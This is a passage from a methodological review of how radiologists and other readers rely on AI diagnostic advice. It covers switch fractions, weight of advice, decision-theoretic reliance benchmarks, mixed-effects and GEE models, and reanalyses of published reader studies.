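The first ratio is above 1 because the reader gave up a right answer more often (five times) than they kept one (four times). The second is below 1 because they accepted right advice more often than they rejected it. The odds use every case, so adding easy cases on which everyone agrees changes both ratios slightly, even though the reader behaves no differently. Adding these cases does not change the proportions.

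With more than two categories, a reader can also settle on an answer between their first choice and the AI's suggestion. For example, a reader who first chose BI-RADS category 2 might see a suggestion of 4 and settle on 3. Researchers should count such partial moves separately from full switches to the AI's answer.

### Radiologists who seldom switched

*Can Domain Experts Rely on AI Appropriately?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a sequential study with eight practising radiologists. Each radiologist read 75 prostate MRI scans and decided whether each patient had clinically significant cancer. They then saw the AI's answer, with any suspicious area outlined, and made a final decision. Biopsy results were the reference standard.

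The AI was right in 69.3% of cases. The radiologists were right in 63.2% before they saw its answer and 66.2% after. They initially disagreed with the AI in 181 of the 600 readings and switched in 37 of those, a switch fraction of 20.4%. Calculated from the published counts, relative AI reliance was 29 out of 109 (27%) and relative self-reliance was 64 out of 72 (89%). Self-reliance was high mainly because the radiologists rarely switched, whether the AI was right or wrong.

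One of the eight readers was unusual, disagreeing with the AI only eight times and switching in six of those cases. The other seven each disagreed 22 to 29 times and switched in 9% to 28% of those cases. Averaging the eight readers' individual rates gives 25%, compared with 20.4% when their readings are pooled.

At least 30 days later, the same radiologists read 100 scans, half of them new. This time they first saw a summary of their own accuracy and the AI's, and the AI's answer was on the screen from the start. They agreed with it in 78.4% of readings, compared with 75.5% of final decisions in the first study. Chen and colleagues suggest that showing the AI's answer early nudged the radiologists towards it. But the AI was also more accurate on the second set of scans (76.0%), which would raise agreement by itself. On the 50 scans that appeared in both studies, the radiologists' accuracy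 hardly changed (65.7%, then 64.7%).

Reluctance to switch is common outside radiology too. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) combined ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions, on tasks from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting fake hotel reviews. People who disagreed with the AI adopted its answer 34% of the time when it was right, and kept their own answer 80% of the time when it was wrong.

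Berger and colleagues use signal detection theory to separate willingness to accept advice from the ability to judge it. Their measure of ability, *d′*, compares the acceptance rates for right and wrong advice after converting each to a position on the normal curve. It is zero when the two rates are equal. Their measure of bias, *c*, is positive for people who tend to reject advice and negative for those who tend to accept it.

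| | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented reader | 63% | 56% | 0.20 | −0.24 |
| Chen and colleagues' radiologists | 27% | 11% | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| Berger and colleagues' ten datasets | 34% | 20% | 0.43 | 0.63 |

The last two columns are calculated from the acceptance rates. The radiologists were better than the invented reader at telling good advice from bad, yet they gained only three points of accuracy from the AI while the invented reader gained seven. This was partly because their AI had less potential to improve their accuracy and partly because they rejected most of its good advice.

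### What initial agreement leaves out

Of these measures, only the odds ratios use the 72 cases in which the invented reader and the AI agreed from the start, and there the cases only add to the total. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) explains that we cannot infer reliance from such cases, because a person who keeps an answer that matches the AI's may be relying on the AI or on their own judgment.

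Leaving these cases out is reasonable, but it excludes a large share of the errors. In the invented example, both the reader and the AI were wrong at first in six of the 18 final errors. In the prostate study, this was true of 112 of 203 (55%). A radiologist who wrongly cleared a scan might have reconsidered on a second look, but seeing that the AI also cleared it could prevent that. The switch fraction would miss this effect. Casolin and colleagues list all eight combinations of right and wrong first answers, advice and final answers, and the technology dominance framework calls the combination in which all three are wrong "detrimental reliance". That label assumes the AI contributed to the error, but two matching answers can't show that it did.

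Readers can also change an answer that already matches the AI's suggestion. This happened three times in the prostate study, and each time the same radiologist changed a correct answer to a wrong one.

The AI may influence even a reader's first answer. In von Felten and colleagues' experiment, 46 people used an AI to help them diagnose invented patients as having a cold, influenza or dengue fever. The researchers noticed that repeated use of the AI could alter the answers people gave before they saw its advice on the next patient. Similarly, a radiologist who learns over 50 cases that the AI flags faint calcifications may start to flag them unprompted. A sequential study would record this influence as initial agreement. Researchers can look for it by checking whether first answers drift towards the AI's over the session, and by comparing them with the answers of readers who never see the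 AI.

### Weight of advice for probabilities

When readers give a probability instead of a category, researchers can measure how far they moved. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, describe the standard measure, called weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (AI's estimate − first estimate)

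The weight of advice is 0 if the reader keeps their first estimate and 1 if they adopt the AI's. In one of the 19 cases where only the AI was right, suppose the reader first put the chance of cancer at 30%, the AI put it at 80% and the reader moved to 60%. The weight of advice is 30 ÷ 50 = 0.6. If the reader recalls patients whose chance of cancer they put above 50%, this change also counts as a switch. If they had stopped at 45%, the weight would have been 0.3, but the switch fraction would not have included the change.

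The weight of advice also captures some of the AI's influence that the switch fraction misses when the reader and AI agree. In one of the 66 cases where both were right, the reader might start at 60%, see the AI's 90%, and move to 75%. Both 60% and 90% would lead to recall, so the decision doesn't change, but the weight of advice is 0.5.

It becomes erratic when the first estimate is close to the AI's. A reader who goes from 68% to 72% after seeing 70% has a weight of 2, and if the reader and the AI start with the same estimate, the formula divides by zero. A few such cases can dominate an average, so a median is safer. (Regression can estimate a weight from all the cases together, without dividing case by case.)

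Small movements can also matter near a clinical threshold. Suppose a reader puts the chance of cancer at 1%, sees that the AI puts it at 40%, and moves to 3%. The weight of advice is only 2 ÷ 39, or 0.05, but the reader has crossed the 2% line between BI-RADS categories 3 and 4, and the woman will have a biopsy. The weight is 0.27 when calculated from log-odds, which stretch out differences near 0% and 100%. Researchers should choose between the probability and log-odds scales before they see the data.

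### The case for following the AI every time

In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) object to judging reliance by counting errors. By that count, the invented reader under-relied on the AI seven times by rejecting correct advice and over-relied on it five times by accepting wrong advice. A hospital might conclude that the reader needs to be both more trusting and more sceptical.

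But suppose the reader cannot tell good advice from bad. When they disagree with the AI, it is right 68% of the time, so their best policy is to follow it every time. Doing so would raise their accuracy from 82% to 85%, but it would also raise their over-reliance errors from five to nine and reduce their relative self-reliance to zero. Judged by error counts, this policy looks like blind deference, even though it is the best one available to the reader.

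Guo and colleagues therefore compare people with an ideal decision-maker who faces the same choice. Their framework has these parts:

- The **reliance level** is the probability that a person chooses the AI's answer when it differs from their own. For the invented reader it is 61%, the same as the switch fraction.
- The **rational baseline** is the better of two fixed policies, always following the AI or always keeping one's own answer. Here it is 85%.
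- The **rational benchmark** is the score of someone who sees the case and both answers, knows how likely each answer is to be right given what they see, and always picks the better bet.
- The **appropriate reliance level** is how often that ideal decision-maker would choose the AI's answer in a disagreement. A person above it over-relies and a person below it under-relies.

To find out why the reader fell short, they add another score, which is the best the ideal decision-maker could achieve if it had to accept advice exactly as often as the reader did. The gap between the benchmark and this score is the **reliance loss**, which comes from accepting advice too often or too rarely. The gap between this score and the reader's actual score is the **discrimination loss**, which comes from accepting advice in the wrong cases.

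The result depends heavily on what the reader could have known, so the table below shows it under three assumptions. In the second, the AI marked an old surgical scar in eight of the 28 disagreements, and the reader was right in six of those eight. The benchmark and the losses are in percentage points of accuracy.

| What the reader could know in a disagreement | Appropriate reliance level | Benchmark | Best score at 61% reliance | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
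|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only that the AI is usually right | 100% | 85.0 | 81.1 | 3.9 | −0.9 |
| Whether the AI marked a scar | 71% | 89.0 | 86.9 | 2.1 | 4.9 |
| Which answer is right | 68% | 94.0 | 92.0 | 2.0 | 10.0 |

The reader under-relies in every row, even though they accepted more than half of the wrong advice. In the first row, they only need to accept more advice. The slightly negative discrimination loss there means they did a little better than someone switching at random, perhaps by luck. In the other two rows, they would gain more by learning when the AI fails.

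Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the difference between the benchmark and the baseline to compare experiments. In the last row the difference is nine points, which makes the reliance loss 22% and the discrimination loss 111%. The two add up to more than 100% because the reader did worse than the baseline. In the first row the difference is zero and the division is impossible, so the losses are worth reporting in percentage points as well.

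No one knows what an ideal reader could extract from a mammogram, so researchers must estimate the benchmark. Guo and colleagues calculate an upper limit by treating every case as unique and its outcome as known, as in the last row of the table. They calculate a lower limit by grouping similar cases and checking the result on held-out data. They use the upper limit for their main results and report that the lower limit supported the same conclusions.

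They then reanalysed three earlier experiments, all with lay participants. In one, people used an AI's help to answer law school admission test questions. The original researchers had suspected that explanations failed to help because people over-relied on the AI. People did accept its answers more often than was ideal, but this did little harm to their performance. Most of their loss came from choosing the wrong answers to accept. In another experiment, on predicting whether defendants would be rearrested, people who answered before seeing the AI's prediction had a smaller reliance loss than people who saw it from the start, but a slightly larger discrimination loss. The third, on fake hotel reviews, was a poor test of teamwork because the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained almost nothing from their opinions.

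The prostate radiologists' results show the opposite pattern to those for the law questions. Across all 600 of their readings, the baseline is 69.3% and the upper benchmark is 81.3%. Someone with perfect judgment who switched as rarely as they did would have scored 69.3%, so their reliance loss is 12 points and their discrimination loss is about three. If they could not have told good advice from bad at all, the benchmark falls to 69.3%, but the reliance loss is still about five points. Both assumptions support Chen and colleagues' conclusion that the radiologists relied too little on the AI, at least if every error counts the same.

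### What the benchmark must include

Radiologists may have good reasons to overrule an AI that is right more often than they are. They may have information the AI lacks, such as the patient's history or an earlier scan. They may also think that missing a cancer is much worse than ordering an unnecessary biopsy. Guo and colleagues' framework can account for both reasons, because its benchmark depends on the information available and on a scoring rule that can penalise some errors more than others. But researchers have to include that information and choose a scoring rule that reflects those priorities. A benchmark based on plain accuracy treats a missed cancer and a false alarm as equally bad.

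The published counts from the prostate study allow a test of the second reason.

| Initial disagreement | Readings | Cancer present | No cancer | Radiologist switched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist said cancer, AI said none | 101 | 19 | 82 | 22 (22%) |
| Radiologist said none, AI said cancer | 80 | 27 | 53 | 15 (19%) |

Following the AI in every reading in the first row would have avoided 82 false alarms but caused 19 missed cancers, a ratio of about four to one. A radiologist who considers a missed cancer five times as bad as a false alarm should have kept their own diagnosis in those cases, unless something on the scan supported the AI's suggestion. If we scored the readings by accuracy alone, keeping that diagnosis would count as a failure to accept good advice.

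The same radiologist should have accepted the AI's answer in every case in the second row, where following it would have found 27 cancers and raised 53 false alarms. Chen and colleagues suggest that caution about missing cancers partly explains why the radiologists did worse than the AI. Caution should have made them more willing to accept the AI's positive results than its negative ones, but they accepted 19% of the positive ones and 22% of the negative ones, so something other than caution kept them from accepting more of the positive results.

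Extra information is not an obvious explanation either, because the AI and the radiologists used the same three types of MRI image. However, the radiologists told the researchers that the AI was weak on poor-quality images and in the transition zone, the inner part of the prostate. If they were right, they had the same kind of knowledge as the scar in the invented example, and a fair benchmark would include it. Researchers could check this by calculating, for each zone, how often the AI was right when it and the radiologists disagreed. Radiologists in a hospital would have a stronger case for overruling the AI, because they also have blood tests and earlier scans.

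The framework assumes that the final decision is either the reader's first answer or the AI's, so it cannot represent a reader who starts at category 2, sees the AI suggest 4 and settles on 3.

### Estimating switches when there is no first answer

A concurrent study has no first answers, but researchers can estimate how often people switched if a separate control group judged the same cases without AI. For each case they compare the shares of each group that agree with the AI:

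acceptance = (share of advised group agreeing − share of control group agreeing) ÷ (share of control group disagreeing)

The denominator includes only people who would have disagreed with the AI, since no one else can switch to its answer. Suppose the invented example had come from two groups instead of one reader, with agreement of 72% in the control group and 89% in the advised group. The result would be (89 − 72) ÷ (100 − 72), or 61%, the same as before. The same calculation gives 63% for right suggestions and 56% for wrong ones.

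The match is exact only because nobody in the example moved away from the AI. If three readers move toward the suggestion and three move away from it, the formula gives zero. It also can't distinguish a reader who changed their mind from one who never formed their own opinion because the suggestion was already there.

Berger and colleagues used this method for four of their ten datasets, calculating acceptance for each case and averaging the results. If a case showed a shift away from the AI, they set its acceptance to zero, reasoning that people had rejected the advice. They also used zero when the ratio was above 1 or when the whole control group already agreed with the AI.

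Setting negative shifts to zero pushes the estimate up. Even if the advice has no effect, the two groups will differ by chance on most cases. Differences towards the AI's suggestion stay in the average, while differences away from it become zero and no longer cancel them out. Suppose five people in each group judge every case, as in the hotel review data, and each has an even chance of agreeing with the AI. The estimated acceptance would average about 19%, although the true figure is zero. With 100 people in each group, it would still be about 5%.

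Counting unanimous cases as zero has the opposite effect and lowers the average. If each control reader has a 90% chance of agreeing with the AI, all five readers in a group will agree with it in 59% of cases. The average could then never exceed 41%, even if every reader who would have disagreed had switched. It would be better to leave unanimous cases out, because they have no room for change and so provide no information about acceptance.

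The two errors may partly cancel, but researchers have no reason to expect them to cancel exactly. A simple alternative is to add up the shifts over all cases, including negative shifts, and divide by the total room for change. Negative shifts can also be real. When Taib and colleagues' readers saw false marks on normal mammograms, they recalled fewer of those women than they had without AI. Setting such shifts to zero would make it look as if the AI had not influenced these readers.

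### Changes of mind that readers report themselves

Researchers can also ask people whether the AI changed their mind. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, asked this of 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers, 43% of whom took part on a phone. Each participant received three of 21 X-ray examinations of the arm or hand. They looked for an abnormality, saw a heatmap of the areas that had influenced the AI, and later saw its yes-or-no diagnosis with a percentage confidence. The AI had performed well in development but was right on only 12 of these 21 examinations.

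| Response | Students | Qualified radiographers |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their mind after the heatmap | 23.5% | 14.3% |
| Reconsidered after the heatmap but kept their answer | 19.8% | 11.0% |
| Changed their mind after the AI's diagnosis | 32.7% | 19.3% |
| Reconsidered after the diagnosis but kept their answer | 27.0% | 12.9% |

The students changed their minds significantly more often than the qualified radiographers at both stages. Many people in both groups had doubts but kept their answer, and the switch fraction would not detect those doubts.

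These percentages are shares of all responses, including those where the participant already agreed with the AI, so they are not comparable with the 20.4% in the prostate study. Based on their first answers, both groups appear to have disagreed with the AI a little under 60% of the time. If every reported change was a switch to the AI's diagnosis, students switched in about 57% of those disagreements and qualified radiographers in about 33%.

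Accuracy gives a different impression. Across all participants, it rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right (from 49.2% to 62.6%) and fell by 4.8 when the AI was wrong (from 62.3% to 57.5%). Dividing each change by the largest change possible, as with a control group, gives a net acceptance of 26% for right diagnoses and 8% for wrong ones. These figures would understate the true switching rates if some people moved away from the AI. On examinations with an abnormality, accuracy fell from 66% to 58% after the heatmap and then rose to 72% after the diagnosis, so comparing only the first and last answers would have missed the harm the heatmap seems to have done.

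The rise of 13.4 points may also overstate the AI's benefit. Participants first answered for one image at a time, but after seeing the AI's diagnosis they answered for the whole examination, which had at least two images. A fracture that is invisible from one angle may be obvious from another, so some of the improvement could have come from seeing all the images together. Rainey and colleagues did ask for an unaided answer on the whole examination just before they showed the diagnosis, but left those answers out of their analysis. Comparing those unaided answers with the final ones would give a much cleaner measure of how often the AI's diagnosis changed someone's mind.

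## Fitting models to repeated decisions by the same readers

Every rate in a reader study summarises many decisions by a limited number of readers about a limited number of cases. To estimate how precise a rate is, and whether it would hold for other readers and cases, researchers need a model that accounts for which decisions share a reader and which share a case.

### Why 2,760 decisions are not 2,760 independent observations

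In the mammography experiment, 92 radiologists scored the same 30 breasts in 15 mammograms. Each decision reflects the radiologist's skill and caution, which are shared across their 30 decisions, as well as how hard the breast is to read and the AI suggestion, which in this experiment were the same for all 92 radiologists. After 50 radiologists have scored a breast, the other 42 add little to what we know about wrong suggestions on other breasts.

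Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues compared accuracy per breast after right and wrong suggestions (78% and 28%) and reported a p-value of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶. A simple chi-squared test on the reconstructed table gives a statistic of about 591, well above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. If the 2,760 decisions are treated as independent, as the test assumes, the 95% confidence interval for the 50-point gap runs from about 46 to 54 points.

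A quantity called the design effect shows how misleading this can be:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

Here *m* is the number of decisions per breast (92) and *ρ* is the correlation between two radiologists' results on the same breast. If *ρ* were 0.2, the design effect would be 19.2, and the 2,760 decisions would carry as much information about the gap as 144 independent ones. The interval would widen to about 33 to 67 points, which is still far from zero, so the chi-squared test gives the right conclusion here but greatly overstates the precision.

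If the effect were weaker, the conclusion could be wrong too. If suggestions had no effect and breasts varied this much in difficulty, a chi-squared test would find a statistically significant difference about 65% of the time, instead of the intended 5%.

Differences in skill between radiologists largely cancel out of this gap, because everyone saw both right and wrong suggestions. They don't cancel when researchers compare groups of radiologists, such as those with and without heatmaps, so the effective sample size for that comparison is closer to 92 than to 2,760.

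Some researchers account for variation among cases but not among readers. *Docs are ROCs* (2020) points out that when researchers pool sensitivity and specificity separately, they almost always base the confidence intervals on the number of cases alone. A more recent example is *MSK-LLaVA* (2026), in which three physicians who were not radiologists read 116 X-ray examinations with and without a fracture-detection model. The researchers averaged the three physicians' results for each examination, then ran a t-test across the 116 examinations.

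That test treats the three physicians as the only ones of interest. If the benefit of the model varied between physicians with a standard deviation of five percentage points, an estimate for physicians in general would have a margin of error of at least 12 points either way, however many X-rays the three read.

### A logistic model with reader and case effects

A mixed-effects logistic model handles readers and cases together. In its simplest form the decision is yes or no, such as whether to recall a woman for further tests. For reader *r* and case *i*:

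log[*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)] = *β*₀ + *β*ₐ*A* + *β*ₜ*T* + *u*ᵣ + *v*ᵢ

- *p* is the probability that the reader recalls the woman.
- *A* is 1 if the AI suggested recall to this reader and 0 if it suggested no recall.
- *T* is 1 if the reference standard shows cancer and 0 if it doesn't.
- *u*ᵣ is the reader's general readiness to recall.
- *v*ᵢ is how suspicious the case looks, beyond what *T* explains.

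The last two terms are random effects. The model treats the reader values as draws from one normal distribution and the case values as draws from another. It estimates the spread of each distribution instead of a separate, unrelated number for every reader and case.

The coefficient *β*ₐ is the change in the log-odds of recall when the AI suggests recall instead of no recall, for the same reader and the same case. If *β*ₐ is 1, the odds multiply by 2.7. A reader with a 30% chance of recalling a woman when the AI suggests no recall would have a 54% chance when it suggests recall. A 90% chance would rise only to 96%.

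Without *T* in the model, *β*ₐ would include agreement that arises because the reader and the AI both recognise cancers. The case effect *v*ᵢ should account for agreement that arises because both find the same cases difficult, but it can do so reliably only if different readers see different suggestions on the same case. The model therefore can't correct for the fixed suggestions in the mammography experiment.

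To estimate influence as the difference from unaided reading, researchers also need to include unaided decisions and give them their own term in the model.

This basic model assumes that a suggestion shifts every reader's log-odds by the same amount. If some readers follow the AI much more than others, the confidence interval for *β*ₐ will be too narrow. Researchers can add a random slope to let the effect vary between readers. In *Clinician Assessment of Laryngeal Disease with Auditory AI before Laryngoscopy* (2026), 32 readers each assessed 25 people, drawn at random from a pool of 195, with and without AI. The main model had random effects for reader and participant, and a further model added a random slope for the AI-assisted round as a check. To test whether traits such as experience mattered, the researchers also used permutation tests that treated the 32 readers, not the 800 pairs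 of assessments, as the independent units.

### Estimating equations and multi-reader multi-case analysis

Generalised estimating equations (GEE) fit a similar equation without *u*ᵣ and *v*ᵢ. Researchers group the decisions into clusters, such as one for each reader, and calculate standard errors from how much the results vary between clusters. These standard errors remain valid even if the researchers assume the wrong correlation between decisions within a cluster. In a mixed-effects model, a wrong assumption about the random effects can distort the result. But GEE needs many clusters, often 40 or more, and the basic version allows for only one kind of cluster at a time.

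The two methods also produce different odds ratios from the same data. A mixed-effects model gives the odds ratio for a particular reader and case, whereas GEE gives a population average, which is closer to 1. If the reader and case effects have a combined variance of 2, an odds ratio of 2.7 from the mixed-effects model corresponds to about 2.2 from GEE. Both are valid, but someone who compares a mixed-effects estimate from one study with a GEE estimate from another could see a difference in the AI's influence that doesn't exist.

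*A Breast Vision Pathology Foundation Model for Real-world Clinical Utility* (2026) used generalized estimating equations (GEE) to account for repeated readings by the same pathologists, and adjusted for study period, task and experience. It describes the pathologists as more than three times as likely to make a correct diagnosis with AI. This figure is presumably an odds ratio, because a probability above one-third can't triple.

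Multi-reader multi-case (MRMC) analysis starts from a summary of performance with and without AI, such as accuracy. It estimates how much the difference would vary if researchers repeated the study with new readers and new cases. In simplified form, with *R* readers and *C* cases:

variance of the difference = (reader part ÷ *R*) + (case part ÷ *C*) + (remainder ÷ *RC*)

Adding cases does nothing to shrink the reader part, which is why three physicians cannot give a precise answer about physicians in general.

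Researchers can apply the same approach to agreement. *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification of Breast-Cancer Pathology AI Agreement* (2026) starts with raw agreement rates and an MRMC benchmark, then builds a model in stages. The model first accounts for differences among readers and image regions, then for how easily both readers and the AI can detect each finding, and finally for any remaining association between readers and the AI. In a study where readers saw the AI's output, that remaining association would include both the AI's influence and any shared difficulty that the earlier stages had missed.

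| Method | What it estimates | Error it guards against | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed-effects logistic model | Effect of the suggestion for a given reader and case | Treating repeated decisions by one reader, or about one case, as independent | Relies on assumptions about the random effects |
| GEE | Average effect across the population | Wrong standard errors when researchers misjudge the correlation within clusters | Needs many clusters |
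| MRMC analysis | Difference in average performance with and without AI | Generalising too confidently from a few readers or cases | Doesn't show which decisions followed the AI |

### An AI as the first reader

Many screening programmes have two radiologists read each mammogram. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues tested what happens when an AI replaces the first radiologist. Four radiologists each gave a second reading of the mammograms of all 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. For each review, the researchers randomly chose whether the first reading came from the AI or from one of five other radiologists. The second reader saw the first reader's marks and could accept them, dismiss them or add more. In half of the reviews, chosen by a separate randomisation, the researchers told the second reader who had read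 first.

This produced 1,760 decisions, eight for each woman (two breasts, four second readers). Sossavi and colleagues used GEE with each woman as a cluster, which accounts for correlation among the eight decisions about her but not among the 440 decisions by each second reader. As checks, they clustered by both woman and second reader, and fitted a mixed-effects model with random effects for both, but no method can do much about having only four second readers.

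| First reader | First reader's accuracy | Accuracy after the second reader |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 74.0% | 80.8% |
| Radiologist | 84.5% | 85.0% |

(The abstract gives 80.8% as the AI's own accuracy, but in the results it is the accuracy of the final decision.)

The odds of a correct final decision were lower when the AI read first, with an odds ratio of 0.75 (95% confidence interval 0.58 to 0.97). This is the **total effect** of replacing a human first reader with the AI. It includes the effects of the AI raising more false alarms than the radiologists and of any difference in how second readers responded to its marks. The researchers assigned the first reader at random, so the women in the two arms should be comparable and the estimate is fairly trustworthy.

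When the researchers added a term for whether the first reader was right, the odds ratio for having the AI first rose to 2.14 (1.45 to 3.15). This estimates the **controlled direct effect**, the effect of having the AI first with the first reader's correctness held fixed. The two odds ratios are consistent because the AI was more than ten points less accurate than the radiologists as a first reader, and the second readers closed more than half of that gap but not all of it.

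### What conditioning on correctness assumes

Sossavi and colleagues interpret the 2.14 as greater scrutiny of the AI. But randomisation does not protect this estimate as it does the total effect, because it balanced the two arms across all the women but not across those whose first reading was wrong. AI and radiologists make different mistakes, and some are easier to spot. Second readers corrected 63% of the AI's false alarms about benign macrocalcifications (large calcium deposits) but 21% of those about benign masses.

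Suppose second readers overturn 60% of obvious errors and 20% of subtle ones, whoever made them. If 70% of the AI's errors and 40% of the radiologists' are obvious, second readers will overturn 48% of the AI's errors and 36% of the radiologists'. The odds ratio would be about 1.6, even though the second readers treated the AI and the radiologists the same way.

To rule this out, the researchers would have to adjust for everything that affects both the first reader's correctness and the second reader's decision. They adjusted for breast density but not for how obvious each error was. Their design does allow a good check, because in half of the reviews the second readers didn't know who had read first, and marks from the AI and the radiologists appeared as the same kind of box. Unless second readers could guess the source, scepticism towards AI could not have affected those reviews. If the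 odds ratio in those reviews were still near 2, it would mean that the AI's errors were simply easier to correct.

The model also assumes that having the AI first has the same effect on the odds whether the first reading is right or wrong. This looks doubtful, because second readers dismissed 13 correctly marked cancers and the AI had marked all 13. If they had been equally ready to dismiss a radiologist's correct marks, the chance that all 13 would be the AI's would be about one in 8,000, or somewhat higher if several dismissals concerned the same cancer. Having the AI first may therefore have helped when the first reading was wrong and done harm when it was right. Separate odds ratios for these two cases would be more informative than a single one.

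### An agreement rate that doesn't match its table

Sossavi and colleagues report that first and second readers agreed on 86.6% of decisions, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.706. Both figures are lower when calculated from their published counts.

| | Second reader positive | Second reader negative |
|---|---|---|
| First reader positive | 504 | 206 |
| First reader negative | 75 | 975 |

agreement = (504 + 975) ÷ 1,760 ≈ 84.0%

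kappa = (0.840 − 0.533) ÷ (1 − 0.533) ≈ 0.66

The 86.6% matches the simple average of the rates in the two arms, 92.8% when a radiologist read first and 80.3% when the AI did. With arms of equal size, that average equals the overall rate, so averaging doesn't explain the gap. An overall rate of 84.0% would require the AI to have read first in about 70% of the reviews, not half.

The first readers' results in the table have the same problem. Their specificity is 71.7%, almost identical to the AI's 71.5%, but an equal mix of AI and radiologists should give about 78%. The final decisions in the table are 82.9% accurate, as expected from two equal arms. One possible explanation is that the researchers entered the AI's result for some breasts that a radiologist had read first, but the published figures can't confirm this.

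The discrepancy could affect the 2.14 as well as the agreement rate, because the model that produced it uses a record of whether each first reader was right. If that record contains the same mistake, the 2.14 is unreliable too. The 0.75 doesn't depend on that record.

### How much weight radiologists give the AI

When readers give probabilities, researchers can estimate how much weight those readers give the AI's evidence relative to their own. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026; first issued in 2023) did this for chest X-rays. *A Dataset for Understanding Radiologist-Artificial Intelligence Collaboration* (Moehring, Kutwal and colleagues, 2025) describes the study's public dataset, Collab-CXR, which contains assessments of 324 past cases by 227 radiologists.

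The radiologists used a slider to give the probability of each finding. They saw the X-ray alone, with the AI's probabilities, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The reference standard was the average judgment of five experienced chest radiologists, so accuracy here means agreement with these experts.

| Design | Radiologists | Cases each | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 159 | 60 | Each case once, with 15 cases in each of the four conditions |
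| 2 | 33 | 60 | Each case in all four conditions, at least two weeks apart |
| 3 | 35 | 50 | Each case without AI and later with it |

Estimating the weights requires the same radiologist's probability for the same patient with and without AI. Only designs 2 and 3 provide this, so the estimates come from 68 radiologists, not 227. The model is:

log-odds of the probability with AI = *b* × (AI evidence) + *d* × (log-odds of the radiologist's own probability) + error

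AI evidence = log[P(AI's prediction | finding present) ÷ P(AI's prediction | finding absent)]

An ideal reader would have *b* and *d* both equal to 1, provided the AI evidence includes only what the AI adds to the reader's own information. Unlike the weight of advice, which measures how far a reader moves towards the AI's estimate, *b* accounts for how informative the AI's prediction is. Agarwal and colleagues call it automation bias when *b* is larger than *d*, and automation neglect when *b* is smaller.

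They estimate *b* at 0.26 and *d* at 0.88. Agarwal and colleagues' November 2025 version used a different machine-learning method to estimate the AI evidence and gave 0.26 and 0.87, so the change of method barely changed the estimates. The standard error of *b* is 0.02, but it allows for clustering by radiologist and not by patient, so it may be too small.

Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of a finding at 30%, and the AI then gives a prediction that is ten times as common in patients with the finding as in those without it. If this evidence is entirely new, an ideal reader would raise the estimate to 81%. With the estimated weights, the radiologist raises it only to 46%.

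### Counting the same evidence twice

The AI's estimate rarely gives the radiologist entirely new evidence, because both are based on the same X-ray. Suppose 10% of patients have a certain finding. A radiologist notices a hazy patch and puts the chance of the finding at 60%, while the AI puts it at 30% based on the same patch. Since the AI has no other evidence, its estimate should probably lower the radiologist's. But 30% is well above the 10% base rate, so a radiologist who treats the AI's estimate as independent evidence will count it in favor of the finding and, with the estimated weights, move up to 67%.

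Agarwal and colleagues call this mistake "signal dependence neglect." They tested for it by fitting three versions of the model, each of which calculates the AI evidence differently.

| AI evidence calculated | *b* | *d* | J-statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| As if independent of the radiologist's own information | 0.26 | 0.88 | 3.25 |
| Allowing for the radiologist's own probability for the same finding | 0.25 | 1.00 | 32.22 |
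| Allowing for the probabilities for all findings | 0.53 | 1.02 | 29.27 |

If a version is correct, its errors should be unrelated to the AI's prediction and to other radiologists' readings of the same case. The J-statistic measures how badly a version fails this requirement, so lower is better. The Rivers–Vuong test strongly favours the version that assumes independence over each of the others (*p* < 0.001). The radiologists therefore seem to set their probabilities as if the AI's evidence were separate from their own. In all three versions *b* is well below *d*, so radiologists underweight the AI whichever version is right, although the size of *b* depends on the version.

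This double counting helps to explain why the AI didn't improve accuracy on average, even though it was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. In 22.5% of assessments, treating the evidence as independent would push a radiologist in the wrong direction, and the AI increased the average error in these cases by 0.042 on a scale from 0 to 1. In 25.1%, it would push them in the right direction without overshooting, and the average error fell by 0.095. In the remaining 52.4%, where they could overshoot, the average error rose by 0.032. Across all assessments, these changes almost cancel out.

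*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) works out mathematically when this kind of double counting makes AI advice harmful. In its model, people who make the mistake still benefit from the AI if little of its information overlaps with theirs. With moderate overlap, a weak AI makes their decisions worse, and only a capable enough one helps. With high overlap, letting either the person or the AI decide alone is always better. The overlap is probably high when a radiologist and an AI read the same X-ray, though somewhat lower if the radiologist also has the patient's history.

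The log-odds equation may not be the best description of how people change their minds. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026) tested it on 377 US residents who judged from photographs whether people were over 21. The AI told them only which answer was more likely. Participants changed their estimates most when the AI contradicted a confident first answer, which is where the log-odds equation predicts small changes. Two other rules fitted the data better. In one, a person's estimate moves a fixed fraction of the way towards a typical belief that matches the AI's recommendation. In the other, the estimate moves part of the way to the nearest one that fits the recommendation, and doesn't move if it already fits.

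The participants were lay people who saw a recommendation without a probability, so the result may not carry over to Collab-CXR. But a suggested BI-RADS category also comes without a probability, so in a mammography study a single value of *b* could hide large changes by radiologists who were confident until the AI disagreed.

### How readers can underweight AI and still follow its errors

The weight *b* describes how far readers move for a given amount of evidence, averaged over all cases. The harm from a particular AI error also depends on how strong the wrong suggestion is and how close the reader already was to changing the decision. An average weight of 0.26 can therefore be consistent with the mammography experiment, where radiologists shared the AI's type of error in 65% of decisions after a wrong suggestion.

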